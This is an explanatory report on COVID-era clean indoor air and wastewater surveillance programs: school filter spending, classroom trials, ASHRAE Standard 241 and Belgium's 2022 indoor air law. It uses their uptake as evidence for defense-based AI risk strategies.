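# Clean Indoor Air and Pathogen Surveillance After COVID-19: What Was Deployed, Why, and What It Implies for Defense-Based AI Risk Strategies

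## What passive defenses are and how their uptake can be measured

Clean indoor air and sewage monitoring help limit infectious disease without requiring any action from the people they protect. Engineers can clean the shared air in a building with outdoor air, filters or germicidal light, and laboratories can test a town's sewage for traces of the pathogens its residents carry. Both ideas are older than COVID-19, but during the pandemic they spread beyond hospitals and specialist laboratories as schools, health departments and national governments budgeted for them, often with emergency money. In May 2023 Joseph Allen, who directs the Healthy Buildings program at Harvard, wrote that the United States might be "on the verge of an indoor air quality revolution" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Op-ed*, 2023).

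What happened to such programs after the emergency is evidence about whether a public that has just lived through a pandemic will pay for protection it cannot see working. This matters for AI risk as well as disease. A defense-heavy AI risk strategy relies mainly on making society harder to harm, and less on limiting what AI systems can do or who has them. Its supporters want governments to install defenses during the adaptation window, the time between a dangerous AI capability first appearing at leading developers and its becoming widely available. These defenses include cleaner air and early warning of new pathogens, which somebody would have to fund.

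### Protection that asks nothing of the protected

A passive defense protects people without their having to do anything. Road safety researchers distinguish passive from active measures in much the same way. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour*, a study of rule-breaking at dangerous intersections, classes education and enforcement as active countermeasures and changes to the roadway as passive ones. Speed humps, for example, slow drivers whether or not they have heard a safety message.

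Masks are at the active end because they help wearers only while worn properly. Vaccines need far less effort, since one appointment can protect for months or years, but each person still has to agree and turn up. CEPR, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that measures which depend entirely on individual compliance tend to fail, and that this is why US workplace regulators put protective equipment at the bottom of their "hierarchy of controls", a ranking of ways to reduce a hazard. This ranking overlaps only partly with the passive-active distinction. *Infection resilient environments* (2022), a study by the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of British engineering bodies, ranks ventilation in the middle, above masks, and vaccination at the top because it removes the hazard.

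Passive protection still depends on a caretaker to change the filters and a building manager to keep the fans running while the building is in use. The California Department of Public Health's *Guidance for Ventilation, Filtration, and Air Quality in Indoor Environments* (2025) notes that a portable air cleaner's rated output applies at its highest speed, so a teacher who turns it down to make it quieter also reduces the protection. Clean air fails through neglect, rather than through refusal or poor use as masks do, and the people in the room may never find out.

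Surveillance fits the definition less neatly. Residents do nothing to be counted in a sewage sample, but the sample protects them only if someone acts on the result, such as by warning hospitals or moving vaccine to the right district, and some of those actions require individuals to do something. For example, according to *Conceptually mapping how investing in essential public health functions* (Amri, Rajan and colleagues, 2025), Liberia adopted a disease surveillance and response strategy in 2004 but had not secured the resources to carry it out, and the strategy did not give the country an effective response to the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

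### How infection travels through shared air

When an infected person breathes, talks, sings or coughs, they give off particles of fluid that contain the pathogen. After years of dispute over the word "airborne", experts agreed in the World Health Organization's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) to call these "infectious respiratory particles". Other people may inhale them, near the source or far from it. The particles can also travel a short distance and land on someone's eyes, nose or mouth, which the report calls "direct deposition".

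Ventilation helps prevent infection by inhalation because many infectious particles stay suspended in the air. In a poorly ventilated room they build up like cigarette smoke, and a person sitting well away from the source can breathe in enough to fall ill. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, a 2021 review, argues that COVID-19 spread mainly by this route because the risk was much higher indoors than outdoors. Large droplets fall to the ground the same way in both settings, so they cannot explain the difference. *Inactivation of Pathogens in Air Using Ultraviolet Direct Irradiation Below Exposure Limits* puts indoor transmission of the original strain at 18.7 times as likely as outdoor transmission. Early outbreak records cannot support that much precision, but the higher risk indoors is clear enough.

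### Counting clean air

Engineers measure how fast a room clears suspended particles in air changes per hour, the volume of air supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. Equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) also count the cleaning done by filters and lamps. A lamp that inactivates airborne virus as fast as three air changes an hour would remove it counts as three eACH. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepts this accounting, but its *Ventilation and Respiratory Viruses* page warns that air cleaning does not replace the outdoor air that building codes require. Filters that catch viruses, for example, do not remove carbon dioxide.

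Take a classroom 30 feet long, 30 feet wide and 9 feet high. Its volume is 8,100 cubic feet, or about 230 cubic meters. Suppose the ventilation system brings in 270 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute. It also recirculates 270 cubic feet a minute through a filter that catches half of the infectious particles, which counts as 135. A portable air cleaner supplies another 270. The clean airflow comes to 675 cubic feet a minute, and

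eACH = (675 × 60) ÷ 8,100 = 5.

Berkeley Lab (2023), a US national laboratory, advises building managers to calculate the figure for each system separately and add the results, which here gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

Five air changes per hour is also the target that the CDC added to its guidance on 12 May 2023, the day after the US public health emergency for COVID-19 ended. Allen noted at the time that a typical home has less than 0.5. The basis for choosing five is thinner than its wide use suggests. According to the California Department of Public Health, the CDC chose it mainly because a Lancet Commission had proposed four to six and because a portable air cleaner of the size that federal guidance recommends for a room delivers about five. Neither reason is a measurement of infections prevented, and the CDC itself says the target will probably reduce the risk of infection by an unknown amount.

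The number of air changes a room needs depends partly on how many people are in it. At five eACH, the example classroom provides 25 people with 27 cubic feet of clean air a minute each. California recommends five air changes an hour or 30 cubic feet a minute per person, whichever is greater, so this room would need 750 cubic feet a minute, or about 5.6 eACH. With ten people, five eACH would be ample.

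Extra air changes also bring diminishing returns. The California Department of Public Health's *Air changes/hour (ACH) and time required for airborne-contaminant removal by efficiency* (2020) gives the time needed to clear 99% of airborne contaminants as 138 minutes at 2 air changes an hour, 46 minutes at 6 and 23 minutes at 12. Those times apply to a well-mixed room after the infected person has left. While that person stays, the concentration settles at a level roughly inversely proportional to the removal rate, so going from 2 to 5 air changes cuts it by about 60%, and going from 5 to 10 halves what remains. Most of the gain therefore comes from bringing poorly ventilated rooms up to a decent level. Even very good ventilation does little to protect someone sitting face to face with an infected person, for whom distance or a mask works better.

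### Testing sewage for one virus or for everything

Wastewater surveillance estimates infection in a community by measuring genetic material from pathogens in sewage. People infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, poliovirus and many other pathogens shed this material, which ends up in the sewer. A sample from a treatment plant pools material from everyone upstream, including people who never see a doctor or take a test.

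Most programs test for listed pathogens, usually with a form of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The laboratory adds short pieces of DNA that match one stretch of a known virus's genome. If that stretch is present, the reaction copies it repeatedly until an instrument can detect and count it. The method is cheap and sensitive, and it produces a number that health officials can follow from week to week. But it detects only the viruses the laboratory chose to look for, so a new virus with no matching stretch would produce no signal, however much of it the sample held. Laboratories often sequence the genomes of the viruses they find to see which variants are circulating, but this too starts from a listed target.

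Metagenomic sequencing does not require a list of target pathogens, so in principle it could detect one that nobody had thought to test for, including an engineered one. A machine reads fragments of all the genetic material in the sample, and software compares them with databases of known genomes to find pathogens and unfamiliar sequences that become more common over time. Nearly all the fragments come from bacteria, viruses that infect bacteria or food plants, and people, so a pathogen that few residents carry may account for a minute share of them. The laboratory has to sequence an enormous amount of material to detect it, which costs money, and then someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is a threat.

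### Who pays and who benefits

Economic theory predicts that markets will supply too little of both defenses, for two reasons that Gaudin, Smith and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Goods for Health*. The first is that one person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay, so potential buyers have reason to wait for someone else to buy it. Disease surveillance is one of their examples, and sewage data fit well because a city that detects a new variant early also warns its neighbors, whether or not they contributed. The second is externalities, which are benefits or costs that affect people other than the buyer and are not included in the price. Preventing an infection is the standard example, because it also protects the people whom the patient would have infected.

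Clean air falls somewhere between the two. An office owner who improves the filters pays the whole bill, while the gains go to tenants' employees, visitors, and the relatives and strangers they would otherwise have infected. The National Engineering Policy Centre calls this a split-incentive problem and expects that small shifts within the construction industry won't solve it. Peter Guthrie, who chaired the study's working group, said in the Royal Academy of Engineering's announcement that developers "will not directly benefit from including health provisions at the design stage". *What is public health?* offers a parallel in tobacco smoke. A bystander can walk away from smoke outdoors, but in grocery stores and offices it reaches nearly everyone, and the externality becomes a public-goods problem. An advocate quoted by Medical Xpress (2021) likewise called indoor air in general "a public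 good" rather than a private one.

Gaudin and colleagues acknowledge that markets provide some public goods where private benefits are large enough. An employer that owns its building, for example, keeps part of the gain when fewer staff fall ill. But many of the people who stand to gain are not yet in the building, and those not yet born cannot pay rent or vote today. The British study's economists estimated that, if another severe pandemic struck within 60 years, pandemic and seasonal influenza together could cost the UK the equivalent of £23 billion a year over that period, of which seasonal influenza accounted for about £8 billion.

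The same economists found that in most settings, health and economic benefits alone would not justify the cost of major building works. They therefore favored cheap improvements and works that also served another purpose, such as saving energy. Low uptake is not proof of shortsightedness, because a government that turns down an expensive refit may be making a sensible choice.

Taxation gets around free riding, but only if legislators choose to spend the money. A separate obstacle to that spending is that the benefits are invisible. Nobody can identify the child who avoided influenza because a school changed its filters, and research on disaster spending suggests that voters reward relief more readily than prevention.

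### Five steps of uptake

Uptake means how far a defense has progressed through five steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Announcements are a poor guide to whether a society has adopted a defense.

| Step | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard or plan written | A published target, technical standard, law or program plan | A call for one |
| 2. Money committed | A sum that a government or funder has assigned to the purpose | Permission to spend general funds on it |
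| 3. Equipment installed | Filters, lamps or sewage samplers in place and working | Orders and announced pilots |
| 4. Still running years later | Continued operation and upkeep | Hardware that staff have switched off or stopped maintaining |
| 5. Results used in decisions | An official or manager who acts differently because of a reading | A public dashboard |

These steps can happen in a different order, since emergency money can arrive before anyone has written a standard for spending it. Completing one step also does not guarantee the next. For example, the Brown University Pandemic Center noted in February 2025 that most US federal buildings did not meet the ventilation standards that already applied to them.

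The steps also matter differently for the two kinds of defense. Clean air starts protecting people at step 3 and continues to for as long as step 4 holds, even if nobody looks at a measurement. Step 5 matters mainly because readings help managers find rooms that need work and give funders some reason to renew. Surveillance protects nobody until step 5. A sewage program can run perfectly for years and prevent nothing if no health officer acts differently because of its results.

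Some forms of funding at step 2 last longer than others. Supplemental funding is one-time emergency money that a legislature approves outside an agency's regular annual budget. A dedicated budget line is money the legislature assigns to a named program within that budget, and the program's supporters must defend it every year. Coverage also matters at every step, because a defense can be at step 4 in a few rich school districts and at step 1 everywhere else.

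## Emergency money for cleaner air in schools

Many American schools needed better air systems before the pandemic. In June 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that 41% of school districts needed to update or replace heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) systems in at least half of their schools. Ujifusa (2020) reported in *Education Week* that some of the systems GAO staff saw had leaked and caused damage. Congress had already begun sending schools emergency money through the Elementary and Secondary School Emergency Relief Fund (ESSER). By March 2021 it had provided nearly $190 billion in three rounds, which GAO's *School Districts Reported Spending Initial COVID Relief Funds on Meeting Students' Needs* (2024) describes.

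| Law | Amount | Deadline for committing it |
|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, March 2020 | $13.2 billion | September 30, 2022 |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, December 2020 | $54.3 billion | September 30, 2023 |
| American Rescue Plan Act, March 2021 | $121.9 billion | September 30, 2024 |

States had to pass at least 90% of the money to districts, in proportion to the federal aid each district already received for educating poor children. Districts could spend it on almost anything connected with the pandemic, including laptops, tutoring, salaries, mental health services and repairs that reduced the spread of the virus. The third law required districts to reserve at least 20% of their share for making up lost learning, but none of the laws reserved money for improving air quality. After the deadline for signing contracts, districts generally had 120 days to pay the bills, though the Department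 of Education granted every extension that states requested for the first two rounds.

### How much went to air

Nobody knows exactly how much emergency money schools spent on cleaner air, because the Department of Education tracked spending in four broad categories. Ventilation fell under "physical health and safety," along with masks, COVID-19 tests, cleaning supplies and general building work. Districts spent $9.1 billion in that category through the 2021–22 school year, or 15.8% of their total spending to that point. The U.S. Department of Education's *Elementary and Secondary School Emergency Relief Fund* report lists another $10 billion for the following year. Spending on cleaner air was therefore an unknown share of about $19 billion.

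The national data record only whether a district spent anything on ventilation. In 2021–22, 46.2% of districts did, while more than 60% spent relief money on cleaning and disinfection. Evidence that COVID-19 spreads by hands and surfaces was weak early in the pandemic and has not become much stronger since, according to Noakes (2025), a ventilation engineer at the University of Leeds, in *Witness Statement of Professor Catherine Noakes*, written for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic.

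Dollar estimates come from districts' plans. Building Design+Construction's *School districts are prioritizing federal funds for air filtration, HVAC upgrades* (2022) reports an analysis of 5,004 districts' plans for the third round of federal aid by the Center for Green Schools, part of a building-industry nonprofit. The districts planned to spend $5.5 billion on filtration and HVAC, more than on any other kind of building work. *Why $10 Billion for School Ventilation Matters for Learning*, by FutureEd, an education think tank at Georgetown University, gives a figure of nearly $10 billion. The larger figure is probably the smaller one scaled up to the whole country. FutureEd's *Financial Trends in Local Schools' Covid-Aid Spending* also used plans from 5,004 districts, worth $64.2 billion, and scaled them up to a national total of $110 billion. The same scaling turns $5.5 billion into $9.4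 billion. By either figure, air accounted for about 9% of the money in the plans.

Districts may not have spent the money as planned, and HVAC spending may not have made the air cleaner, since a new rooftop unit can cool a classroom without bringing in more outdoor air. Officials in 12 of the 17 districts that GAO interviewed also said they had used relief money to free up general funds, which could then go to longer-term building work that no relief report would count.

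The Institute for Reforming Government's *ESSER III Final Report* (2025) describes the problem in Wisconsin, where this conservative think tank tried to track $1.49 billion through 450 districts. The institute found no state or federal source that was centralized, timely and easy to understand, so it built its own dashboard, which still relied on budgets that districts had submitted in advance.

### Why districts chose as they did

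Air quality projects competed with teaching and payroll for the emergency money. Districts put nearly half of what they spent through 2021–22 into students' academic, social and emotional needs, and about 40% of all spending went to salaries. GAO's interviews show that grant size limited what a district could do about its buildings. One large urban district that received over $1 billion spent nearly $2 million on HVAC in a single school. A small rural district that received less than $2 million upgraded one wing of one school and saved the rest for learning loss and mental health.

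Temporary money gave districts one reason to favor equipment. Officials in two districts were wary of hiring permanent staff they could not pay later, and state officials advised against commitments that would outlast the fund. An HVAC unit is a single purchase, although the regular budget has to cover its filters, electricity and repairs. Thirteen of the 17 districts told GAO they had used relief money for HVAC or other air improvements, but GAO chose the 17 for their variety, so they are not nationally representative.

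Fifteen of the 17 districts reported trouble getting equipment and supplies, and ten struggled to find vendors, contractors or staff. One district gave up on a new HVAC system because it would take at least 18 months to arrive and the district feared missing the deadline. Portable air cleaners that plug into a wall socket avoid most of these delays, but they do not fix a broken ventilation system.

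Poorer districts were more likely to plan ventilation work and other repairs, according to FutureEd's *How District Poverty Levels Influence Covid-Relief Spending*. They had received more money per pupil, and many had put off repairs for decades. McMorrow Reports compares the $8.5 billion that districts in the Center for Green Schools analysis planned to spend on all building work with an estimated $85 billion annual shortfall in school facilities spending, so the plans would have covered only about a tenth of one year's shortfall.

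Construction was also among the last work to finish. The Virginia Department of Education reported that 23 of the state's districts had received extensions to March 28, 2026 to pay third-round bills, and that the little money left in August 2025 was mainly for building and HVAC projects. By K-12 Dive's count, about 1.2% of the whole third round went unspent.

### Boston and Los Angeles: filters still in use

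Boston did more than most districts. Many of its schools have no central ventilation, so in 2020 the district began by inspecting 27,000 windows and repairing 12,000. Boston Public Schools' *Air Quality* page also lists more than 6,400 exhaust fans and a portable air cleaner for every classroom. The cleaners use high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which capture nearly all airborne particles. In schools with HVAC systems, the district installed more than 4,300 filters rated MERV 13, a US grade for filters that catch at least half of even very fine particles.

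The upkeep has continued, at least in part. The district says it changes the portable cleaners' filters every six months. Better evidence comes from a City of Boston tender, *Furnish & Install HVAC Filters at Various BPS*, to supply and fit HVAC filters in the schools. Bids were due by February 9, 2026, more than five years after the program began.

Since 2022, Boston has also connected more than 4,400 sensors to a public dashboard that shows carbon dioxide, particles, temperature and humidity in real time, according to Hounsell's *Clearing the Air*. The district says it uses the readings to find and fix problems and to argue for investment in its buildings. But three years after the sensors went in, it was still working out how staff should respond to bad readings. In 2025, a team working with the district won a grant to write a plan for responding to high-pollution events and to study how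 much classrooms use their air cleaners, according to *Clean Air in Classrooms*.

England had a similar experience with simpler devices. By June 2022 the government had given state-funded schools and colleges 386,699 carbon dioxide monitors. In a study of four schools, Noakes and other researchers found that staff welcomed the monitors but paid less attention to them over time. Some staff could not act on high readings because their windows did not open.

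The Los Angeles school district also kept the MERV 13 filters it put into its HVAC systems because of COVID-19. It was still using them in the 2022–23 school year, when Simona, Bartell and Vieira (2025) ran the trial described in *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial*. Boston and Los Angeles are large districts with university researchers close by, so they are poor guides to what happened elsewhere. Federal rules require long-term reports on some of the work. Colorado districts, for example, must report every year through 2040 on each property they built or improved with relief money, according to the Colorado Department of Education's *ESSER Grantee/Subgrantee Reporting* page. But those reports cover the status of the property, not its air quality.

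### Munich: 9,515 air cleaners and no count

Munich bought portable air cleaners for its schools in a rush. On July 28, 2021, the city council voted to put them in classrooms for years 1 to 6, after a joint motion from most of the large parties and what the City of Munich's paper calls great public interest. The council approved up to €21.7 million and asked the Bavarian and federal governments to refund the full cost, including running costs. Deliveries began that September.

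Munich's final purchase was larger, at 9,515 units for €10.3 million, including three years of maintenance, and the state refunded half. Kraus (2025), the head of the city's school department, gave these figures in *Kosten für Luftfilteranlagen während der Pandemie*, a reply to a question from councilors. The price was about €1,085 a unit, less than a third of what the original budget implied. Three-quarters of the rooms received units that disinfect air with ultraviolet light (UV-C), or roughly 7,000 units if each room had one. Portable UV-C units normally keep a conventional lamp inside a case because its light harms eyes and skin, whereas far-UVC lamps are meant to shine directly into occupied rooms.

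The councilors also asked how many units were still running and what had become of the others. Kraus's department had no figures for either, though some schools may still be running their units. The city pays for maintenance only for the first three years. That is also the minimum period of use that Bavaria's grant rules set for portable cleaners, according to a government answer published by the Bavarian Landtag. Kraus noted that the UV-C units needed no maintenance for their first 3,000 hours, which they would reach after about two and a half years if used six hours a day for about 190 school days a year.

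### Effects on classroom air

Filters clean classroom air when people leave them on. The main British evidence comes from Class-ACT, a trial in Bradford that the UK health department funded with £1.85 million. The researchers randomly assigned 10 primary schools to HEPA cleaners, 10 to UV-C devices and 11 to a control group, then tracked air quality and illness absence from September 2021 to April 2022. Classrooms with HEPA cleaners had 48% less particulate matter on average (Noakes, Burridge and colleagues, 2025, *Class-ACT*).

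The UV-C part of the trial produced no result. Britain had no clear guidance on using such devices in schools, and the team could not switch them on for several months. The team had also hoped to test lamps that disinfect the air near the ceiling, but many primary school ceilings were too low. Munich was installing its UV-C units during the same school year. The classroom evidence Noakes cites for germicidal ultraviolet is from the 1940s and 1950s, when the ultraviolet appeared to reduce measles and chickenpox but not influenza.

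Particle readings are a useful stand-in for virus because, in a well-mixed room, a filter reduces fine particles by about the same percentage whether they came from traffic or from a child's breath. In Los Angeles, HEPA cleaners reduced fine particles by 39.9% in classrooms that already had MERV 13 filters. Simona and colleagues could not say whether this cut in pollution improved anyone's health, because the air was already very clean, but the percentage reduction is what matters for infection. *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (Bonan, Granella and colleagues, 2025) reports a 32% reduction in five primary schools in Milan, where researchers randomly assigned air cleaners to classrooms.

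In a much larger trial, described in *Do Air Filters Improve Student Learning?*, Kremer, Romero and Saavedra (2025) randomized 357 public schools in Bogotá and deliberately kept supervision light to learn what filters would do under ordinary conditions. Fine particles fell by only about 4% in both 2023 and 2024, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers had warned that teachers might unplug the filters because of noise or a shortage of sockets, and that open windows and vents would let in outdoor air. The much larger reductions of 30% to 50% in the smaller trials suggest that much of a filter's benefit depends on the room and on whether people keep it running.

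Only one of these trials measured viruses in the air. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari et al., 2025) analyzed air samples that an asthma trial had collected in 200 classrooms in the northeastern United States before the pandemic. About half the rooms had working HEPA cleaners. The others had identical machines without filters, so teachers and students did not know which they had. The odds of high virus levels were 50% lower with real filters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92% lower to more than three times higher. Classrooms typically had three different viruses in the air, and real filters reduced that by about one.

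The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of the expected size, because it was only large enough to reliably detect a reduction of about two-thirds in the odds. Each room had four cleaners, each delivering 3,000 liters a minute, for a total of 720 cubic meters an hour. In a typical classroom of 247 cubic meters, this adds about 2.9 eACH to the existing 3.3, which should cut the concentration of airborne virus by nearly half.

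### Effects on infection and absence

There is less evidence on illness, and Noakes gives two reasons. Halving the amount of virus a child inhales may prevent few infections if the rest is still enough to infect them, and children who breathe clean air in class can catch the same virus at home or on the bus.

The Bradford result is encouraging but provisional. Illness absence was more than 20% lower in schools with HEPA cleaners, a figure SecEd's *School attendance time to clean the air* attributes to Noakes. The team did not test pupils, so it can't say how much of the illness was COVID-19, and some schools in both groups had large outbreaks. With about ten schools in each group, a few outbreaks could shift the average considerably. The absence results had still not appeared in a journal in September 2025, but Noakes believes they had already helped persuade the Department for Education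 to supply air cleaners to schools with the worst ventilation. The department had provided 8,026 by June 2022.

In Milan, absence fell by 12.5%, at a cost of about €11 per day of absence avoided. Another version of the study found reductions of 28% for particles and 11% for absence, according to the review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*. Milan's air is badly polluted, so some of the benefit probably came from less irritation of children's lungs rather than from fewer infections.

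Researchers compared clusters of COVID-19 cases in schools with and without mechanical ventilation in Italy's Marche region, and found that the risk of infection was up to 80% lower with it. The study was observational, and Noakes points out that the researchers estimated ventilation rates instead of measuring them and could not rule out other differences between the schools. For example, the schools with mechanical ventilation may have been newer or less crowded. An 80% reduction is also larger than the Bradford trial would suggest for halving airborne particles.

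Other trials found no benefit. HEPA filters had no effect on COVID-19 transmission in a German kindergarten, where small children play close together. In 2026 the care-home trial *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* found no reduction in residents' infections, in outbreaks or in staff absence after researchers placed portable filters in bedrooms and communal rooms. This result may not apply to classrooms, because staff who wash and feed residents are close enough to infect them even with a filter running. But the trial was large and randomized and measured infections directly, and no published school trial of similar strength contradicts it. A Dutch trial in 180 classrooms, which Janssen, Linde and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating air cleaner effectiveness in schools*, will mainly add evidence on particles and microbes in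 the air.

Kremer and colleagues make a different case for filters, as insurance against the next pandemic. In Bogotá, test scores rose slightly in 2023 and not at all in 2024. But the filters cost about $2 per student a year, by the paper's ratios, and the researchers estimate that pandemic school closures cost an average of about $31 per student a year in lost future earnings. Filters would pay for themselves if they made closures 7% less likely. No trial has tested whether they would, and filters that remove 4% of the particles in a classroom would give a government little reason to keep its schools open.

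## Ventilation standards and laws: ASHRAE 241 and Belgium's act

Schools that bought air cleaners with emergency money had no general duty to keep them running, and US building codes did not set how much clean air a room needs to limit infection. A technical standard or a law can address both problems and last longer than a grant. The United States got a voluntary standard, ASHRAE 241, in 2023. Belgium passed a law in 2022 that provides for inspectors and fines. As of December 2026, neither appears to have obliged any building owner to supply cleaner air.

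### A standard written in six months

ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, writes technical standards that governments often copy into building codes. Standard 62.1, its main ventilation standard for schools, offices and shops, sets a minimum supply of outdoor air. The rates are meant to dilute body odor and vapors from furniture and building materials enough that most people find the air acceptable, and they do not target infection.

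According to slides from the Environmental Law Institute, Standard 241 grew out of talks between ASHRAE and the White House COVID-19 Response Team, which asked the society for a national standard on controlling pathogens in buildings. The slides give two reasons for the standard: building codes do not address infection risk, and most buildings face little regulation of their air after they open, which leads to lax maintenance.

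According to ASHRAE, Standard 241 took six months from authorization to completion, including a public review, and four months from the committee's first meeting. Technical standards usually take years. ASHRAE approved it in June 2023, about six weeks after the public health emergency ended. At publication, it did not have the approval of the American National Standards Institute, the body that accredits most US standards. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the White House COVID-19 response, called it "one of the most important public health interventions I have seen in years" (quoted in Building Science Corporation, 2023).

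### Clean air per person, in periods of high risk

Standard 241 sets an "equivalent clean airflow" for each person in a room. It counts the same sources of clean air as eACH, but measures airflow per person instead of room volumes per hour. The rate is 40 cubic feet a minute in a classroom, 30 in an office and 80 in a gym, where people breathe hard and an infected person gives off more virus. Sherman explains in *Overview of ASHRAE Standard 241* that the rates are meant to make the risk equal across types of space. They cover only long-range spread through the air of a room.

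Owners have to supply this airflow only in "infection risk management mode", which is used during a bad influenza season or a new epidemic. At other times the building can run on its ordinary ventilation. Sherman writes that "authorities" trigger the mode, but the standard sets no infection rate at which it must begin. Unless a health department has the legal power to order it, the owner decides.

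Building owners have to prepare before the high-risk mode is needed. *ASHRAE Standard 241 Control of Infectious Aerosols* (Bahnfleth, 2024) lists the steps. The owner works out how much more clean air each space would need in that mode, chooses between outdoor air, filters and air cleaners, and records the decisions in a "building readiness plan". The owner then makes repairs and upgrades, and switches to the high-risk mode when necessary. A school district with such a plan would know before a pandemic began which rooms needed equipment.

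Standard 241 supplements Standard 62.1. Bodenschatz, in *ASHRAE's new standard aims to reduce the risk of airborne disease*, notes that a building must meet current codes and ventilation standards before an owner can apply 241. Standard 241 also covers homes, hospitals and existing buildings, and sets requirements for operation and maintenance as well as design.

### Twenty-five people in one classroom

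The example classroom from the first section has 900 square feet of floor, a volume of 8,100 cubic feet and 25 occupants. For a classroom, Standard 62.1 requires 10 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute for each person plus 0.12 for each square foot of floor:

(25 × 10) + (900 × 0.12) = 358 cubic feet a minute.

Standard 241 requires 25 × 40 = 1,000 cubic feet a minute of clean air from all sources, so

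eACH = (1,000 × 60) ÷ 8,100 = 7.4.

Meeting the CDC's target of five air changes per hour in the same room requires 675 cubic feet of clean air per minute, so Standard 241 calls for nearly 50% more than the CDC does.

In a room with few people, 241 requires less than the CDC's target. With ten people in the classroom, it requires only 400 cubic feet a minute, or 3 eACH, and the two targets are equal at about 17 people. The difference is larger in offices. Five people in a 1,000-square-foot office with a 9-foot ceiling need 150 cubic feet a minute under 241, which is 1 eACH, a fifth of the CDC's target.

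The reason to set a rate per person is that, in a simple model, each person's risk depends on the airflow per person. Suppose a share *p* of the population is infectious, a room holds *N* people, and it receives clean air at a rate *Q*. The expected number of infectious people in the room is *pN*. Once the air reaches a steady state, the concentration of virus is proportional to *pN* ÷ *Q*, and so, at low doses, is each person's risk. That is the same as *p* divided by the airflow per person, *Q* ÷ *N*. The room's volume does not affect this result, although the virus takes longer to build up in a large room, which lowers the risk for people who stay only briefly. The CDC's target has the advantage that a building manager can apply it without knowing how many people will turn up.

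Closing the gap with portable filters would be fairly cheap. The example classroom needs another 325 cubic feet of clean air a minute to meet ASHRAE 241, which two more cleaners like the one it already has would supply. If each costs $300 and uses $80 worth of filters a year, the pair would cost $1,400 over five years, or about $11 a year per occupant. Electricity during school hours would add less than a dollar to that. At the price Munich paid, spread over three years, the pair would cost about €29 a year per occupant.

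The United States has roughly 50 million public school pupils, so $11 each comes to about $550 million a year. The roughly $9.4 billion that districts planned to spend on air quality from the third round of relief money would have covered that for 17 years. Many classrooms start well below the CDC's target, so the full cost would be higher. Noise may be the bigger obstacle, because few teachers would want three air cleaners running at top speed during a lesson.

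### No binding adoption of Standard 241

ASHRAE (2025) notes in its energy standard, 90.1, that compliance is voluntary until a jurisdiction makes it mandatory through legislation. States and cities usually do this by adopting a model code, a template for building rules that refers to technical standards by number. If the model code omits a standard, each state would have to add it separately.

No US state, city or model code appears to have made Standard 241 mandatory. Bodenschatz, writing for the engineering firm IMEG, describes it as a standard of care that no jurisdiction had adopted as code, and says owners decide when to apply it. ASHRAE (2024) promotes 241 as "code-enforceable", but this means only that an inspector could enforce it if a government adopted it. The best evidence of its current status is ASHRAE's list of policy priorities for 2026–27. Three years after publishing 241,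 ASHRAE was still recommending that model codes refer to it, and named no place that had adopted it. ASHRAE also complained that most states had not adopted current standards and codes in general.

No major landlord, school system or federal agency appears to have publicly committed to 241 across its buildings either. Some owners may follow it without announcing it, and others may have used it to choose equipment. The standard has completed the first of the five steps of uptake.

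Part of the difficulty is that Standard 241 does not fit easily into a building code. Inspectors mostly check plans and equipment before a building opens, while 241 is largely about how an existing building runs during an outbreak, perhaps 20 years later. A state could more easily require new buildings to be capable of reaching the 241 rate. That would affect only the small share of buildings that go up each year, but including the extra capacity in the design would cost less than adding it later.

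### What Belgium's law requires

Belgium has regulated workplace ventilation since 1946. Its current workplace code requires employers to take measures that generally keep carbon dioxide below 900 parts per million (ppm), or to supply 40 cubic meters of air an hour per person. The code protects workers, so it does not cover every room the public uses.

In September 2022 the health minister, Frank Vandenbroucke, presented a bill to extend protection to the public. According to the parliamentary committee's report on the bill, *Projet de loi relatif à l'amélioration de la qualité de l'air intérieur* (Vanpeborgh, 2022), he made the case for passive defense, saying that better indoor air would be the one COVID-19 measure to stay because it benefits everyone without imposing daily constraints.

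The law, dated 6 November 2022, covers enclosed spaces open to the public, such as shops, stations, schools, care homes, restaurants, gyms and theaters. World Health Network's *Belgium Clean Air Law* (2022), an English translation, lists the operator's duties:

- use a meter that measures at least carbon dioxide
- write a risk analysis of what improves and worsens the air
- write an action plan if the analysis shows a need for one
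- apply for a certificate and display the resulting label
- keep running the space under technical conditions at least as good as those at the time of certification.

The law also sets two reference levels. Level A means less than 900 ppm of carbon dioxide, or 40 cubic meters of outdoor and purified air per person per hour, of which at least 25 must come from outdoors. Level B means less than 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, or 25 cubic meters of outdoor air per person per hour.

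The carbon dioxide limit and the airflow requirement for each level roughly agree. A seated adult breathes out about 19 liters of carbon dioxide an hour. Mixed into 25 cubic meters of outdoor air, that adds 760 ppm to the 400 ppm that the law assumes for outdoor air, for a total of 1,160. At 40 cubic meters the total is 875. The two measures diverge when a room relies on filters, which don't remove carbon dioxide. A restaurant that reaches level A with 25 cubic meters of outdoor air and 15 of filtered air per person per hour would measure close to 1,200 ppm, so it would have to show its airflow instead.

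In the example classroom, the Belgian levels compare with the American targets as follows.

| Target | Clean air per person (cubic feet a minute) | Total for 25 people | eACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 62.1 (outdoor air) | 14 | 358 | 2.7 |
| Belgian level B (outdoor air) | 15 | 368 | 2.7 |
| Belgian level A | 24 | 589 | 4.4 |
| CDC, 2023 | 27 | 675 | 5.0 |
| California | 30 | 750 | 5.6 |
| ASHRAE 241, high-risk mode | 40 | 1,000 | 7.4 |

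Level B is thus almost the same as ordinary American ventilation, and level A is slightly below the CDC's target. Both are far below the rate in Standard 241, which owners would have to supply only in periods of high risk.

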